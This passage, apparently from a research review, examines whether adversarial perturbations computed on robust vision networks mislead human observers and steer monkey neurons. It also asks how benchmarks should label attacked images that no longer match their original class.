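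Wichmann and Geirhos argue that recurrence cannot be essential in principle. A recurrent network that runs for ten steps computes the same thing as a deeper network without loops that repeats the same weights in ten successive blocks. Loops save neurons and energy but make no new computation possible. If later processing protects people, the protection must come from what the brain computes in that time, which a network without loops could in theory learn to compute.

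Extra time could also help for a less interesting reason. People who look for longer gather more evidence, and random errors in their perception average out. They can also move their eyes and bring each part of the picture into sharp central vision, which nobody can do in 63 milliseconds. Some invented numbers show how far simple averaging could go. Suppose that a photograph provides 10 units of evidence for "cat", that a perturbation takes away 1 unit, and that random variation in the viewer's perception has a standard deviation of 12 units after a glimpse and 3 after a long look:

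| Task | Without the perturbation | With the perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Name one picture after a glimpse | 80% say "cat" | 77% say "cat" |
| Name one picture after a long look | Over 99.9% say "cat" | 99.9% say "cat" |
| Pick the more dog-like of two copies after a long look | 50% pick either copy | 59% pick the perturbed copy |

The perturbation has the same strength in all three rows, but it causes extra errors after a glimpse, almost none after a long look, and a clear bias when the evidence for "cat" is the same on both sides. This is close to the pattern in the experiments, and explaining it requires no special defence against adversarial perturbations. Time also helps with ordinary image damage. In *Benchmarking the speed–accuracy tradeoff in object recognition by humans and neural networks*, people traded speed for accuracy when experimenters altered a picture's colour, blurred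 it or added noise.

Unlimited viewing time may not remove the effect at large budgets. Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat-and-dog test with no time limit and about 50 new participants. People made mistakes on 13.5% of the pictures with upright perturbations and 8.9% of those with flipped ones. This 4.6-point gap is within the range of 4 to 9 points for the glimpsed pictures, although people made fewer mistakes overall. The comparison is rough, because one group took the test in a laboratory and the other online, and the untimed test covered only one pair of categories. The researchers take the result as a sign that perturbations of 32 levels may partly hide the features that distinguish a cat from a dog. If so, some of the extra errors in the original experiment may also have come from hidden features rather than from a resemblance to the other animal.

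Separating these explanations would require showing the same perturbed pictures for a range of durations while people keep their gaze fixed. If the errors disappeared at around 150 to 200 milliseconds, before the eyes normally move, eye movements could not be the reason. Comparing the adversarial pictures with flipped controls at each duration would show whether longer viewing reduces errors from these perturbations in particular or from noise in general.

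## Do attacks designed on more human-like models work better on people?

Attacks designed on more human-like models do work better on people in the most thoroughly tested case, which compares robust networks with ordinary ones. Perturbations computed on a robust network can make most people name the wrong animal, while equally large perturbations from an ordinary network of the same design have almost no effect. By several measures, though not all, robust networks resemble people and monkeys more closely than ordinary networks do. But the perturbations that change people's answers are visible, and about ten times larger than those the robust network was trained on.

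### Why a robust model's mistakes make sense to people

Ordinary training rewards a network for using anything in a photograph that helps predict the label, whether or not people would notice it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) perturbed pictures to make a network mislabel them, then trained a new network on those pictures with the wrong labels, so a picture that people saw as a dog might be labeled "cat". The new network classified unaltered photographs far better than chance, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that occur in real pictures of cats, even though people don't see them.

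Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, use a small mathematical example to show how adversarial training changes what a classifier relies on. The label is +1 or −1, and one strong feature equals it 95% of the time. Each of the other features is weak, equal to the label times a small number η plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

Suppose there are 10,000 faint features and η is 0.03. Any one of them predicts the label barely better than a coin toss (51%). But when the label is +1, their average is about 0.03 with a standard deviation of only 0.01, so the sign of the average is right 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained only for accuracy will rely on this average. An attacker who can move every feature by 0.06 then shifts the average from 0.03 to −0.03, and the classifier is almost always wrong:

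| | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy when every feature can move by 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier using the average of the faint features | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Classifier using only the strong feature | 95% | 95% |

The second classifier stays accurate under attack because a change of 0.06 cannot turn +1 into −1. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, in their example, any classifier that is right 99% of the time without an attack can be right at most 19% of the time under it. They also prove that adversarial training leads to a classifier with the accuracy shown in the second row.

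To fool that classifier, an attacker has to change the strong feature a lot. If people also use the strong features in photographs, such as the outline of an ear, a successful attack will change what people see too. Tsipras and colleagues expect some overlap between the features that networks and people use, because adversarial training teaches a network to ignore small changes that people already ignore. This is reasonable, but the mathematics doesn't guarantee it, because two observers can ignore the same changes and still use different features.

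The example also suggests why perturbations transfer easily between ordinary networks but poorly to people. Networks trained on similar photographs learn the same faint features, so an attack on those features works on all of them.

### Changing what people report

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested the prediction on 119 people. They computed perturbations on four ResNet-50 networks that differed only in training. One had standard training, and the other three had each trained against ℓ2 perturbations of up to 1, 3 or 10, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. The pictures came from nine categories: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. The perturbations pushed each picture away from its true category in one experiment and toward a chosen wrong category in another.

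Participants worked online. A picture appeared at the centre of the screen for 200 milliseconds, followed by a blank grey screen instead of a noise mask. The participant then chose among nine labelled buttons, with no time limit. Some trials showed only a blue circle or triangle, which anyone paying attention should identify correctly, and the experimenters used these trials to correct for careless answers. Compared with the older experiments on ordinary networks, people had longer to see the picture, and the correct answer was always one of the options.

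At a budget of 30, perturbations from the network trained at 3 changed about 90% of people's reports, while those from the ordinary network had a very weak effect. The 90% figure alone doesn't show that people saw a different animal, because someone who could make out nothing and guessed among nine buttons would be wrong 89% of the time. The targeted experiment does show this, because people chose the category the experimenters had selected 60% of the time, and guessing would give 11%. Perturbations from the ordinary network had no targeted effect, and neither did blending in a photograph of the target category at the same budget.

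The effect did not depend on the particular starting photographs. It was 51% for pictures of the same animals from another source, 55% for arbitrary photographs from the internet and social media, and 70% for random noise. However, many of the pictures made from noise were unconvincing for some categories. The method could also combine two categories, such as frog and bird, in one picture, and people's labels were then split between the two.

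People were still less sensitive than the networks. An attack designed on one network has to transfer to affect people, so for a fair comparison, Gaziv and colleagues tested the perturbations on a second robust network, trained separately in the same way. Perturbations had to be about twice as large to change people's answers as often as the second network's. The gap was much larger for perturbations designed on an ordinary network, which fooled a second ordinary network but hardly affected people.

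Viewing time made little difference between 100 and 800 milliseconds. If later processing in the brain corrected these errors, they should have become rarer with longer viewing. A simpler explanation is that the perturbed picture contains more evidence for the new category than for the old one, so looking longer only makes people surer of the wrong answer.

More adversarial training did not always produce better attacks on people. Attacks designed on the network trained at 1 worked much less well than those designed on the network trained at 3. Training at 10 was slightly worse than training at 3, because people began to choose the target category more than 10% of the time at a budget of 11 instead of 9. Blending in another photograph required a budget of 47 for the same effect. A plausible reason for the peak is that a lightly trained network still relies on some features that people don't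 use, while heavy training also removes faint features that people do use, such as the texture of fur. The attacker then has to use more of the budget on coarse changes.

The type of adversarial training also matters. Gaziv and colleagues report that attacks designed on networks trained against ℓ∞ perturbations worked significantly less well on people than attacks designed on networks trained against ℓ2 ones. Most leading robust ImageNet models are trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, including all 21 that Reznik and colleagues compared with people. The 60% figure therefore applies to one architecture with one kind of training, and attacks designed on other robust models may mislead people less.

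### How large is a budget of 30?

If an ℓ2 budget of 30 is spread evenly over all 150,528 values of a picture, each value moves by

30 / √150,528 ≈ 30 / 388 ≈ 0.077

which is about 20 levels on the 0–255 scale. If the perturbation covers only a quarter of the picture, the same budget allows about 39 levels per value. An attacker could also spend it all on turning 300 black pixels white, enough for a solid patch of about 17 by 17. Any of these changes is visible.

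The same conversion puts results from different experiments on one scale. The last column gives the typical change per value when the change is spread over the whole picture:

| Change | ℓ2 length | Levels out of 255 |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation that people detect no better than chance | 1 | 0.7 |
| Training budget of the best guide network | 3 | 2 |
| People start to report the chosen category (10% of answers) | 9 | 6 |
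| People report the chosen category 60% of the time | 30 | 20 |
| Largest perturbation in the 2018 glimpse experiments | 49 | 32 |
| Typical difference between two unrelated ImageNet photographs | 130 | 85 |

Guo and colleagues asked 50 people whether two pictures shown in quick succession were identical. With a perturbation of length 1, the participants were right 51% of the time.

The strongest effects on people thus occur at a budget of 30, ten times the robust network's training budget. Adversarial training only teaches the network to keep its answers stable up to 3, so it did not require the network's mistakes at 30 to make sense to people. The study's most surprising result is that they did. The result does not reveal a human weakness to the tiny perturbations that defeat ordinary networks, since even the best guide had little effect on what people reported at a budget of 3.

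The size of the perturbations alone doesn't explain the result either. Random noise of length 30 hardly affects people, and the ordinary network's perturbations were just as long. But the comparison with blended photographs is weak, because blending spreads the budget thinly over the whole second photograph, including its background. Guo and colleagues point out that above a budget of about 20, an attacker can fool people without a model by pasting a small picture of the target into the image. A pasted animal would have been a harder baseline to beat. It would also be unclear whether the altered picture should keep its old label, as it is for many of the 60%.

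### Guides fitted to the brain

Adversarial training uses no data from people or animals. Experimenters have to change a network's resemblance to the brain directly to find out whether that resemblance itself makes the network more useful for designing attacks. Two studies with monkeys did this.

*Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation* compared attacks based on ordinary networks with attacks based on a network fitted to neurons. The experimenters trained a linear formula to predict the responses of 22 face-selective neurons in one monkey from the last convolutional layer of an ordinary ResNet-101. The formula explained about 40% of the variation in the neurons' responses to new pictures. The experimenters then altered pictures of human faces until the predicted response looked like the response to monkey faces, and asked people which kind of face they saw. People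 had at least a second to look at each picture.

At the largest size tested, a typical change of 28 levels per value, the neuron-fitted attack succeeded 64% of the time. An attack on 14 ordinary networks together, including the same ResNet-101, was generally ineffective. This difference does not by itself show that fitting a model to the brain makes it a better guide, because the attacks also had different goals. The neuron-fitted attack matched a whole pattern of activity, while the other pushed for a label. Matching the activity that monkey faces produce inside an unfitted ResNet-101 would have separated the effect of fitting to neurons from the effect of the goal.

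The advantage also appeared in only one direction. Mixing in a picture of the target, which requires no model of the brain, was the best way to make monkey faces look human (77% success) and to make noise look like a face (94%).

In the second study, Guo and colleagues recorded from 21 sites in the inferotemporal cortex of a monkey. Each day they used a network to compute perturbations intended to change the activity at each site as much as possible, showed the monkey the perturbed images, and retrained the network on the neurons' actual responses. Between the second day and the sixth, the effect of the smallest perturbations (length 1) grew 2.7 times. The model's fit to the neurons improved over this period, while the architecture and the method of attack stayed the same. Some of the improvement may be narrow, though, because the network was learning from the outcomes of its own earlier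 attacks.

Guo and colleagues started from a robust ResNet-50 because it was the best of the candidates they screened. They compared networks with different amounts of adversarial training by how similar they were to inferotemporal cortex, how well they predicted its responses and how strongly their perturbations affected it. A network trained at a budget of 2 did best on all three tests. Gaziv and colleagues found the strongest effects on people at a budget of 3, so both results suggest that a moderate amount of adversarial training works best.

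Small changes to a picture could greatly alter the neurons' responses. Many inferotemporal neurons respond more to some categories than to others. At one site that responded weakly to dogs, a perturbation of length 2.5, or under 2 levels per value, raised the response to dog pictures to the level of the site's most effective category. At length 10, sites fired about 310 times a second on average, against 216 for the unaltered pictures they responded to most. Yet the altered dogs did not usually look like members of the category that the site responded to most. A neuron's activity can change without a matching change in perception, so an attack that controls a neuron does not necessarily mislead the animal.

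The monkey's neurons were about ten times less sensitive than units in an ordinary ResNet-50, but no harder to disturb than units in robust networks. These measurements probably understate the neurons' true sensitivity, because the experimenters could attack the artificial units with exact gradients but the neurons only through an imperfect model.

Later work from the same laboratory controlled several neurons at once. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) recorded from about ten sites at a time in three monkeys. They fitted a model overnight and computed perturbations meant to raise activity at some sites without affecting the others. At one site, unaltered pictures produced between 54 and 294 spikes per second, and perturbed ones produced an average of 514. Across four experiments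 with more complicated targets, the intended change was about two and a half times the unintended change. The experimenters could barely see the perturbations.

Each picture needed its own perturbation. When the team searched for a single pattern that would have the intended effect on any picture, the model predicted no effect on average. The model also generally overestimated how much the neurons would respond, so even a model good enough to steer neural activity still differs from the brain in important ways. According to Reznik and colleagues, the model used to design the perturbations was adversarially trained, as in Guo's experiments. The 2025 study did not compare it with a model without adversarial training, and it did not test whether the monkeys mistook one object for another.

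### Good predictors can be poor guides

In *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with a robust one. They fitted both networks to neurons in the face-selective areas of two macaques, using responses to 800 photographs. The two networks predicted responses to new photographs about equally well. The researchers then used each network to alter ten photographs in 11 steps, from images that should suppress a neuron to images that should excite it, and showed the altered images to the monkeys the next day.

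If a network has captured what a neuron responds to, the neuron's activity should rise steadily with the steps. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and measured activity at the five most reliable sites:

| | Robust ResNet-50 | Ordinary ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| First monkey | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| Second monkey | 0.71 | 0.31 |

The robust network's images emphasised the contours of faces, while the ordinary network's relied more on local textures such as hair and fur. Wang (2025), a conference abstract in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, describes a larger version of the experiment with five macaques and ten networks. Adversarially trained versions of both a ResNet and a vision transformer (a self-attention network) controlled neurons as intended, so the advantage is not limited to one architecture. Reznik and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Prince and colleagues that also reports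 stronger control with adversarially trained networks.

*A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) explains how two networks can predict equally well but differ so much as guides for designing attacks. Photographs vary a lot in coarse structure but very little in their finest detail, so a model can give that detail far too much weight without making worse predictions about photographs. An attack targets whatever has the most weight, so it concentrates its limited changes on the detail.

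Some invented numbers make this concrete. Suppose a neuron responds only to a coarse feature, which varies across photographs with a standard deviation of 10. A fine feature varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. One model has the neuron's true weights, and another adds a weight of 5 on the fine feature. Each then guides a perturbation of length 1:

| | Weights (coarse, fine) | Correlation with the neuron on photographs | Predicted change | Actual change |
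|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | 1, 0 | 1.000 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Model with a spurious weight | 1, 5 | 0.999 | 5.1 | 0.2 |

Testing the models on any realistic set of photographs would not distinguish them, but one is five times as effective as the other at controlling the neuron. The less effective model also predicts a far larger effect than it produces. Similarly, a perturbation designed on an ordinary network can severely disrupt the network without affecting a person.

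Scores based on predicting responses to photographs, which make up most neural alignment benchmarks, are therefore a poor guide to which models will produce effective attacks on people. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (McNeal and Ratan Murty, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from tests on models. Most of the highly predictive brain models tested changed their predictions drastically after imperceptible perturbations.

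Studies disagree on whether adversarial training improves ordinary neural prediction. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum, spatial frequency* also found the advantage of robust networks in monkey V1 mentioned earlier. Prince and colleagues found no difference in the face-selective areas. *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose differences between predictive encoding models of human fMRI* found that adversarial training made models of human brain scans more robust but worse at predicting the scans.

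The pattern holds for hearing too. Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere (2025), in *Universally Controversial Stimuli Reveal that Adversarial Robustness Improves DNN Prediction Accuracy*, compared an ordinary and a robust network trained to recognise spoken words in background noise. The two networks did about equally well at predicting brain scans of people listening to natural sounds. The researchers then synthesised sounds for which the networks' predictions were as unrelated as possible, and played them to six new listeners. The robust network's accuracy stayed high throughout the auditory cortex, while the ordinary network's fell to near zero. Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere (2026), in *Neural prediction decorrelation reveals that adversarial robustness substantially improves DNN prediction accuracy*, report the same advantage in every region they tested.

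These listeners did not have to identify anything, so the experiments cannot show that a robust network's sounds mislead people. The closest behavioural evidence comes from *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, which found that people recognised metamers from adversarially trained networks better than metamers from ordinary ones, for both sounds and pictures. Attacks on robust speech recognisers would therefore plausibly affect listeners more than attacks on ordinary ones, but the published tests measured recognition rather than deception.

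### New weaknesses or old ones?

Adversarial training makes a network harder to fool with small perturbations, but large perturbations designed on it mislead people more effectively than those designed on an ordinary network. The training could have introduced the weaknesses that the network shares with people. The ordinary network could also have had them already, with attacks not needing them because easier weaknesses were available.

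The example from Tsipras and colleagues shows that new weaknesses are possible in principle. Suppose an attacker leaves the 10,000 faint features alone and turns the strong feature from +1 to −1. The ordinary classifier, which averages the faint features and gives the strong one no weight, still answers correctly. The robust classifier gets it wrong, as would a person who relied on the strong feature, so it has gained a weakness that it shares with people. But exploiting that weakness takes a change of 2, more than thirty times the 0.06 that defeats the ordinary classifier, so an attacker limited to small changes would do much better against the ordinary one.

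Real ordinary networks are less extreme, because they use outlines and other visible features to some extent. It would take an experiment to find out whether a dog repainted to look like a cat would fool them. Gaziv and colleagues already have pictures known to mislead people and four suitable networks, all ResNet-50s with the same architecture and training photographs. But in their main results, each network judged only perturbations computed on itself or on its twin. Showing the robust network's pictures to the ordinary one would need no new participants and would separate the remaining weaknesses from the imported ones.

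The closest existing test favours the explanation that human-like models retain weaknesses already present in ordinary networks. In *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, human faces altered with the neuron-fitted model made people see a monkey more often than the other altered pictures did. The same faces fooled ordinary networks 80% to 100% of the time, even with the smallest alterations tested, about 14 levels per pixel value. The ordinary networks therefore shared this weakness without being fitted to neurons. The evidence isn't fully independent, because the neuron-fitted model was built on one of the ordinary networks tested.

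Neural control experiments support the same conclusion. Wang, Prince and their co-authors note that some networks can't generate images that drive neurons, but can still predict which images from other networks will. Such a network must already respond to the patterns that matter to the neurons. Its own images fail because it also responds strongly to patterns that don't matter, and an attack exploits those first. If the same is true of people's judgements, adversarial training mostly removes the network's responses to irrelevant patterns, leaving the attacker with the features that people and networks already shared.

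Prince and colleagues found images on which only the robust network's predictions matched the neurons' responses. But they had optimised those images to make the two networks disagree, so the ordinary network's errors could come from irrelevant detail added to the images rather than from a lack of the features the neurons use.

The attempt to turn noise into faces gives a clearer candidate for an imported weakness. People readily saw a face when the experimenters mixed a faint one into the noise, and the best methods succeeded about 60% of the time even at the smallest size. Ordinary networks were much harder to fool. The standard attack on them needed a typical change of 73 levels per value to succeed half the time, more than it would take to replace the noise with a photograph of a face. The comparison favours the networks, because an attack on a network had to make "human face" outrank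 about a thousand other labels, while people had been told to look for faces and had only two answers to choose from. Even so, ordinary networks seem to lack people's readiness to see faces, and a model trained to give human answers to such pictures would have to learn it.

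## When an image fools both the model and people, which of them is wrong?

The answer depends on what makes a label correct. Suppose an attacker perturbs a photograph of a cat until a model and most people call it a dog. Both are wrong if the correct label is the one the photograph had before the attack, but if people's judgement decides what a picture shows, both are right and there is no shared weakness. Which standard we use doesn't matter for most small perturbations, because people who take their time still see the cat. But attacks on robust models sometimes change what people see, and then the standard affects how robust a model appears to be.

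### Four possible standards

The table applies four standards to that photograph, to the duck-rabbit (a drawing that people can read as either animal) and to the equal lines of the Müller-Lyer illusion:

| Standard | Cat photograph that now looks like a dog | Duck-rabbit | Müller-Lyer lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label before the change | Cat | No earlier label | No earlier label |
| Verdict of a person with unlimited time | Dog | Either animal | Unequal by eye, equal with a ruler |
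| Physical facts | A cat sat in front of the camera | Ink on paper | Equal |
| Best guess from the pixels | Depends on how common such alterations are | Close to even | Equal |

Benchmarks use the original label because a program can then score any number of perturbed images without anyone having to say what they show. This works as long as the perturbations are too small to change the content of a picture, but drawings and illusions that weren't made by altering a labelled image have no original label.

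Asking people what an image shows works better for large changes, since an image of a cat with a dog painted over it is now an image of a dog. But most people see the two equal lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion as unequal no matter how long they look at them, so by this standard the lines would be unequal. People could get the right answer with a ruler, but then the standard would be measurement instead of human perception.

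The physical facts determine the right answer for the illusion, and they are what matter when a camera monitors a road. They are less useful for an edited file, because, as Elsayed and colleagues point out, a perturbed picture probably no longer corresponds to a photograph of any real scene. That makes its true category philosophically difficult to define.

The best guess from the pixels depends on where the picture came from. Suppose 10,000 pictures on the internet look like this dog, of which 9,900 are pictures of real dogs and 100 are altered pictures of cats. "Dog" is then the best answer and is right 99% of the time. In a test set where an attacker has made every cat look like a dog and every dog look like a cat, the best answer for the same picture is "cat", and "dog" is wrong.

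Elsayed and colleagues used the original label as the correct answer because people could never be wrong if their own judgement were the standard. They compare the problem to asking whether a number is prime, which has a correct answer that people in a hurry will often miss. They also kept their perturbations small enough that, in their view, a person with unlimited time would still give the original label. Someone who gave a different label after a glimpse was therefore wrong by both the original label and the judgement people would reach with more time. These two standards conflict only when a picture still looks like something else after a long look, as many pictures do after the large perturbations that Gaziv and colleagues computed on robust networks.

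### Attacked images that no longer fit their labels

Bartoldson and colleagues found that a standard benchmark also contains such pictures. They ran AutoAttack with a budget of 8 on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, and their best model failed on 2,629. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 then labelled the attacked versions of those images. The three people worked at home over several days, choosing among the ten categories and marking their confidence as low or high. They later labelled the same images without the perturbations.

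The team counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one rater gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those (about 284), the model and most of the raters made the same wrong choice. The team calls these images "deceptive" and calls the other invalid images, which show no object clearly, "ambiguous".

| | Images | Share of the model's failures | Share of the test set |
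|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 1,902 | 72% | 19.0% |
| Invalid, ambiguous | about 443 | 17% | 4.4% |
| Invalid, deceptive | about 284 | 11% | 2.8% |
| All failures | 2,629 | 100% | 26.3% |

If the original labels are correct, the deceptive images are shared weaknesses in the strict sense, but they account for a minority of the model's failures. Even for the most robust CIFAR-10 model of its time, nearly three quarters of the failures were on pictures that the raters could still recognise. The study also can't show whether adversarial training introduced the shared weaknesses or left them in place, because the team did not test an ordinary model on the 284 images.

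Three raters are very few, and all of them worked on the project. The validity rule can also err in both directions. If an attacked picture could equally be a horse or a dog, and all four raters guess, at least two will pick the original label 69% of the time, so many ambiguous pictures will count as valid. On the other hand, the rule doesn't account for whether the raters could recognise the picture before the attack. On average they were right on about 64% of the attacked images, 25% below their accuracy on the unperturbed versions, so they must have misread between 11% and 15% of the unperturbed pictures too.

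The 2,629 failures also include about 630 pictures that the model got wrong without any attack, since its accuracy on unaltered images was 93.68%. AutoAttack normally leaves such pictures as they are, so some of the 727 invalid images may be unaltered photographs that were already tiny and unclear.

### The ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues used the same ratings to estimate how well people would do on the whole attacked test set. They assumed that people would recognise all 7,371 images on which the model had withstood the attack. The three raters averaged about 1,675 correct answers on the rest, so the estimate is

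(7,371 + 1,675) / 10,000 ≈ 90.5%

The same calculation gives 85.3% for GPT-4, which got 44% of the model's failures right.

They also estimated a ceiling for models. They trained networks of different sizes on different amounts of synthetic data, in more than 200 training runs, and fitted a formula to the resulting loss L:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here N is the number of weights in the network, D is the number of training images, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink toward zero as the network and the training set grow, so E is the loss that no amount of scale removes. If the synthetic images were perfectly realistic, E would be 0.48. A second fit relates loss to accuracy under attack:

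accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L

For L = 0.48, this gives 89.8%, very close to the human figure. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that the benchmark can't be solved in its current form, because about a tenth of the attacked images no longer fit their labels and neither people nor models can be expected to get them right.

The two figures may agree partly by chance, since a more flexible version of the formula gave an E of 0.52, which would put the ceiling for models at 86.8%. The extrapolation also goes far beyond the team's experiments, which together used a little over 10²² arithmetic operations. The team estimates that a model would need about 10³⁰ operations of training to match people.

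A more basic problem is that the two ceilings describe different tests. The formula predicts how a future model would do against perturbations computed on that model. The raters saw perturbations optimised to fool one particular network, and any effect on people was a by-product. The team notes that its figures do not show how people would perform if someone attacked them directly. Such an attack would probably mislead people on some of the 7,371 pictures that the team assumed they would get right, so the 90.5% estimates the share of pictures whose labels still fit after an attack on this model.

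### Rescoring the benchmark

Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing invalid images from the test. This raises their model's score from 73.71% to 79.49% (7,371 out of 9,273) and the estimate for people to 96.46%. The gap between them hardly changes, from 16.8 to 17.0 points, so invalid images explain why nobody could reach 100% but not why the model trails people.

The correction applies only to this model, because an attack on a different network would make different pictures invalid. Every new entry in a ranking would therefore need its own human raters. The correction can also only raise a score, because the raters looked only at the model's failures. For some of the 7,371 pictures counted as successes, there may be a perturbation within the budget that makes a horse look like a dog to people while the model still classifies it as a horse. The benchmark would count that classification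 as correct, although it is an error by the human standard.

In April 2026, the public ranking RobustBench still placed the same model first on CIFAR-10, with 73.71%. *MeanSparse* (2024) describes an addition to robust networks that suppresses small variations in their internal activity. With this addition, the Bartoldson model scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but 73.10% under a stronger attack that accounted for the added step. The best score on CIFAR-100 was 42.66%. On ImageNet, *VanillaBench* (2026) reports 62.12% for a Swin-L network with the MeanSparse step. All these scores use the original labels, with no check on whether the attacked images still fit them.

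### When the model should have changed its answer

*A general metric for identifying adversarial images* (Kumar, 2018) shows a digit 6 that becomes a 5 when a single pixel changes. A model that labels both images as 6 is stable under that change but wrong about the second image.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) calls this fault excessive invariance. In an invariance attack, the attacker reverses the usual aim and looks for a small change that alters people's answer but not the model's.

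Making a model more stable can make this fault worse because distance in pixels is a poor measure of how different two pictures look. Suppose that adding a few strokes to a drawn 3 changes the image by a distance of 4 and turns it into a 5, while adding a grey background changes it by a distance of 6 and leaves it a 3. A model that is stable only for changes smaller than 4 may be fooled by the background, but one that is stable for changes up to 6 must call the 5 a 3. No single limit on the size of the change rules out both errors.

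Photographs have the same problem. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet picture with a pineapple, an ℓ2 change of 19. Random noise of the same ℓ2 size was imperceptible. A distance measure that always agreed with human labels would solve the problem, but they prove that finding one is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because anyone who had it could label a new picture correctly by finding the closest labelled picture.

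They tested the idea on handwritten digits, the only images on which models of the time stayed robust to large changes. For each of 100 digits, a program found the closest digit of another class, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and used it to alter the original within the allowed limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled both altered and unaltered digits, and an alteration counted as a success if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. When each pixel could change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, the program succeeded on 37% of its digits and the researcher on 88%.

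One of the models they tested had a mathematical proof that it would give the original label for at least 87% of test digits under any attack within a budget of 0.4. The proof is correct, but on the digits altered by hand, the model agreed with people only 12% of the time, about the rate of random guessing among ten digits. If the original labels are the standard, the model did well and people were fooled. That is absurd for a digit that someone deliberately redrew as a 5, so the original label can't be the standard at large budgets.

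Ordinary networks did better on these images than adversarially trained ones. Among digits altered within a budget of 0.3 that people now read as a different digit, an ordinary network agreed with people on 33%, and a network adversarially trained at that budget agreed on none. Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of networks with budgets from 0 to 0.4. The larger the training budget, the less often the network agreed with people, and even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 did worse than an ordinary one. Adversarial training protects very little against attacks larger than those used in training, but it still reduced agreement with people on digits with larger alterations. A network trained at 0.2 did worse than an ordinary one on digits altered by 0.3 or more.

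Normal tests do not reveal the fault because the digits in the collection are centred, upright and tidy, and few if any natural examples fall between a 3 and a 5. A network can rely on cues that predict the label in this collection but do not define the digit. For example, the number of bright pixels predicts an 8 fairly well, and still does after changes of 0.4. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training attacks made networks agree with people more often, but those trained with large attack budgets still did worse than an ordinary network.

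Adversarial training can even teach this fault directly. Bartoldson and colleagues show a picture of a horse that their training attack turned into something between a horse and a dog. The training still rewards the network for answering "horse". When the attack is allowed to change images this much, adversarial training makes a model less like people by teaching it errors that they do not make.

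Tramèr and colleagues expected photographs to show the same conflict once models became robust enough. Sharif and colleagues (2018) had found that changes of 25 could reliably fool people on CIFAR-10 images, yet some developers were already training models on those images with a budget of 32. The invalid images from 2024 suggest that the conflict starts at the usual budget of 8 for a small percentage of pictures.

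### Pictures that dissolve into noise

An attacker can also drop the upper limit on the change. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, describes a program that moves a picture at least a chosen distance from the original while keeping the model's answer correct. An ordinary ResNet-18 went on naming CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, with almost complete confidence, at every distance tested. Five people saw the same images and could answer "cannot tell":

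| ℓ2 length of the change | Typical change per value (levels out of 255) | Model correct (%) | People correct (%) | People who "cannot tell" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 85 | 7 |
| 5 | 23 | 100 | 63 | 11 |
| 8 | 37 | 100 | 37 | 37 |
| 16 | 74 | 100 | 8 | 83 |

The human figures are rough, because each rests on 12 to 40 judgements, but the decline is far too large to be due to chance. Unlike the altered digits, which turn into something else, these pictures dissolve into coloured noise. People did about as badly with random noise of the same magnitude.

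The model is less clearly wrong here. A second network, which the program had not used, still correctly named 49% of the most heavily altered pictures, compared with 15% when the change was random noise. The pixels must therefore contain some information about the original object that people can't use. The program probably put some of it there, because it adjusts the picture to keep the correct label likely. The model's answer may be a reasonable guess from the pixels, although its near-certainty is harder to defend, and a person would still be right to say that the picture shows nothing recognisable.

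Adversarial training gave no protection against this attack, which succeeded every time on a network that withstood ordinary attacks on 45% of pictures. The attack succeeded almost every time on every model, so there was hardly any variation behind the correlation of −0.02 across defences that Borji cites to conclude that the two kinds of robustness are unrelated. The result is compatible with the earlier finding that adversarial training makes excessive invariance worse. Tramèr and colleagues altered digits without reference to any particular model, and found that robust networks ignored the changes more often than other networks did. Borji's program searches for changes that one particular network will accept, and finds them whether or not that network is robust.

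### Checking attacked images with people

The judgements of three colleagues and GPT-4 are weak evidence of what thousands of pictures show. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) offer a more careful procedure for collecting human judgements of attacked images in *SCOOTER*. They study unrestricted attacks, which recolour or redraw a picture without a fixed limit on pixel changes, so only people can confirm whether the picture still looks natural and shows the same thing.

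By their definition, an attack succeeds only if the most common human label stays the same, the model's label differs from it, and people find the altered pictures about as realistic as unaltered ones. The first condition excludes pictures that fool most people, which Wiyatno and colleagues' definition also excludes but Elsayed and colleagues' does not.

Participants take the test online after passing checks of colour vision and comprehension. Hidden attention checks later remove those who aren't looking carefully. Each person rates 50 real and 50 altered pictures on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). An attack passes only if the results show that its pictures are rated within 0.2 points of real ones. Failing to find a difference isn't enough, because a small or careless study can easily miss one.

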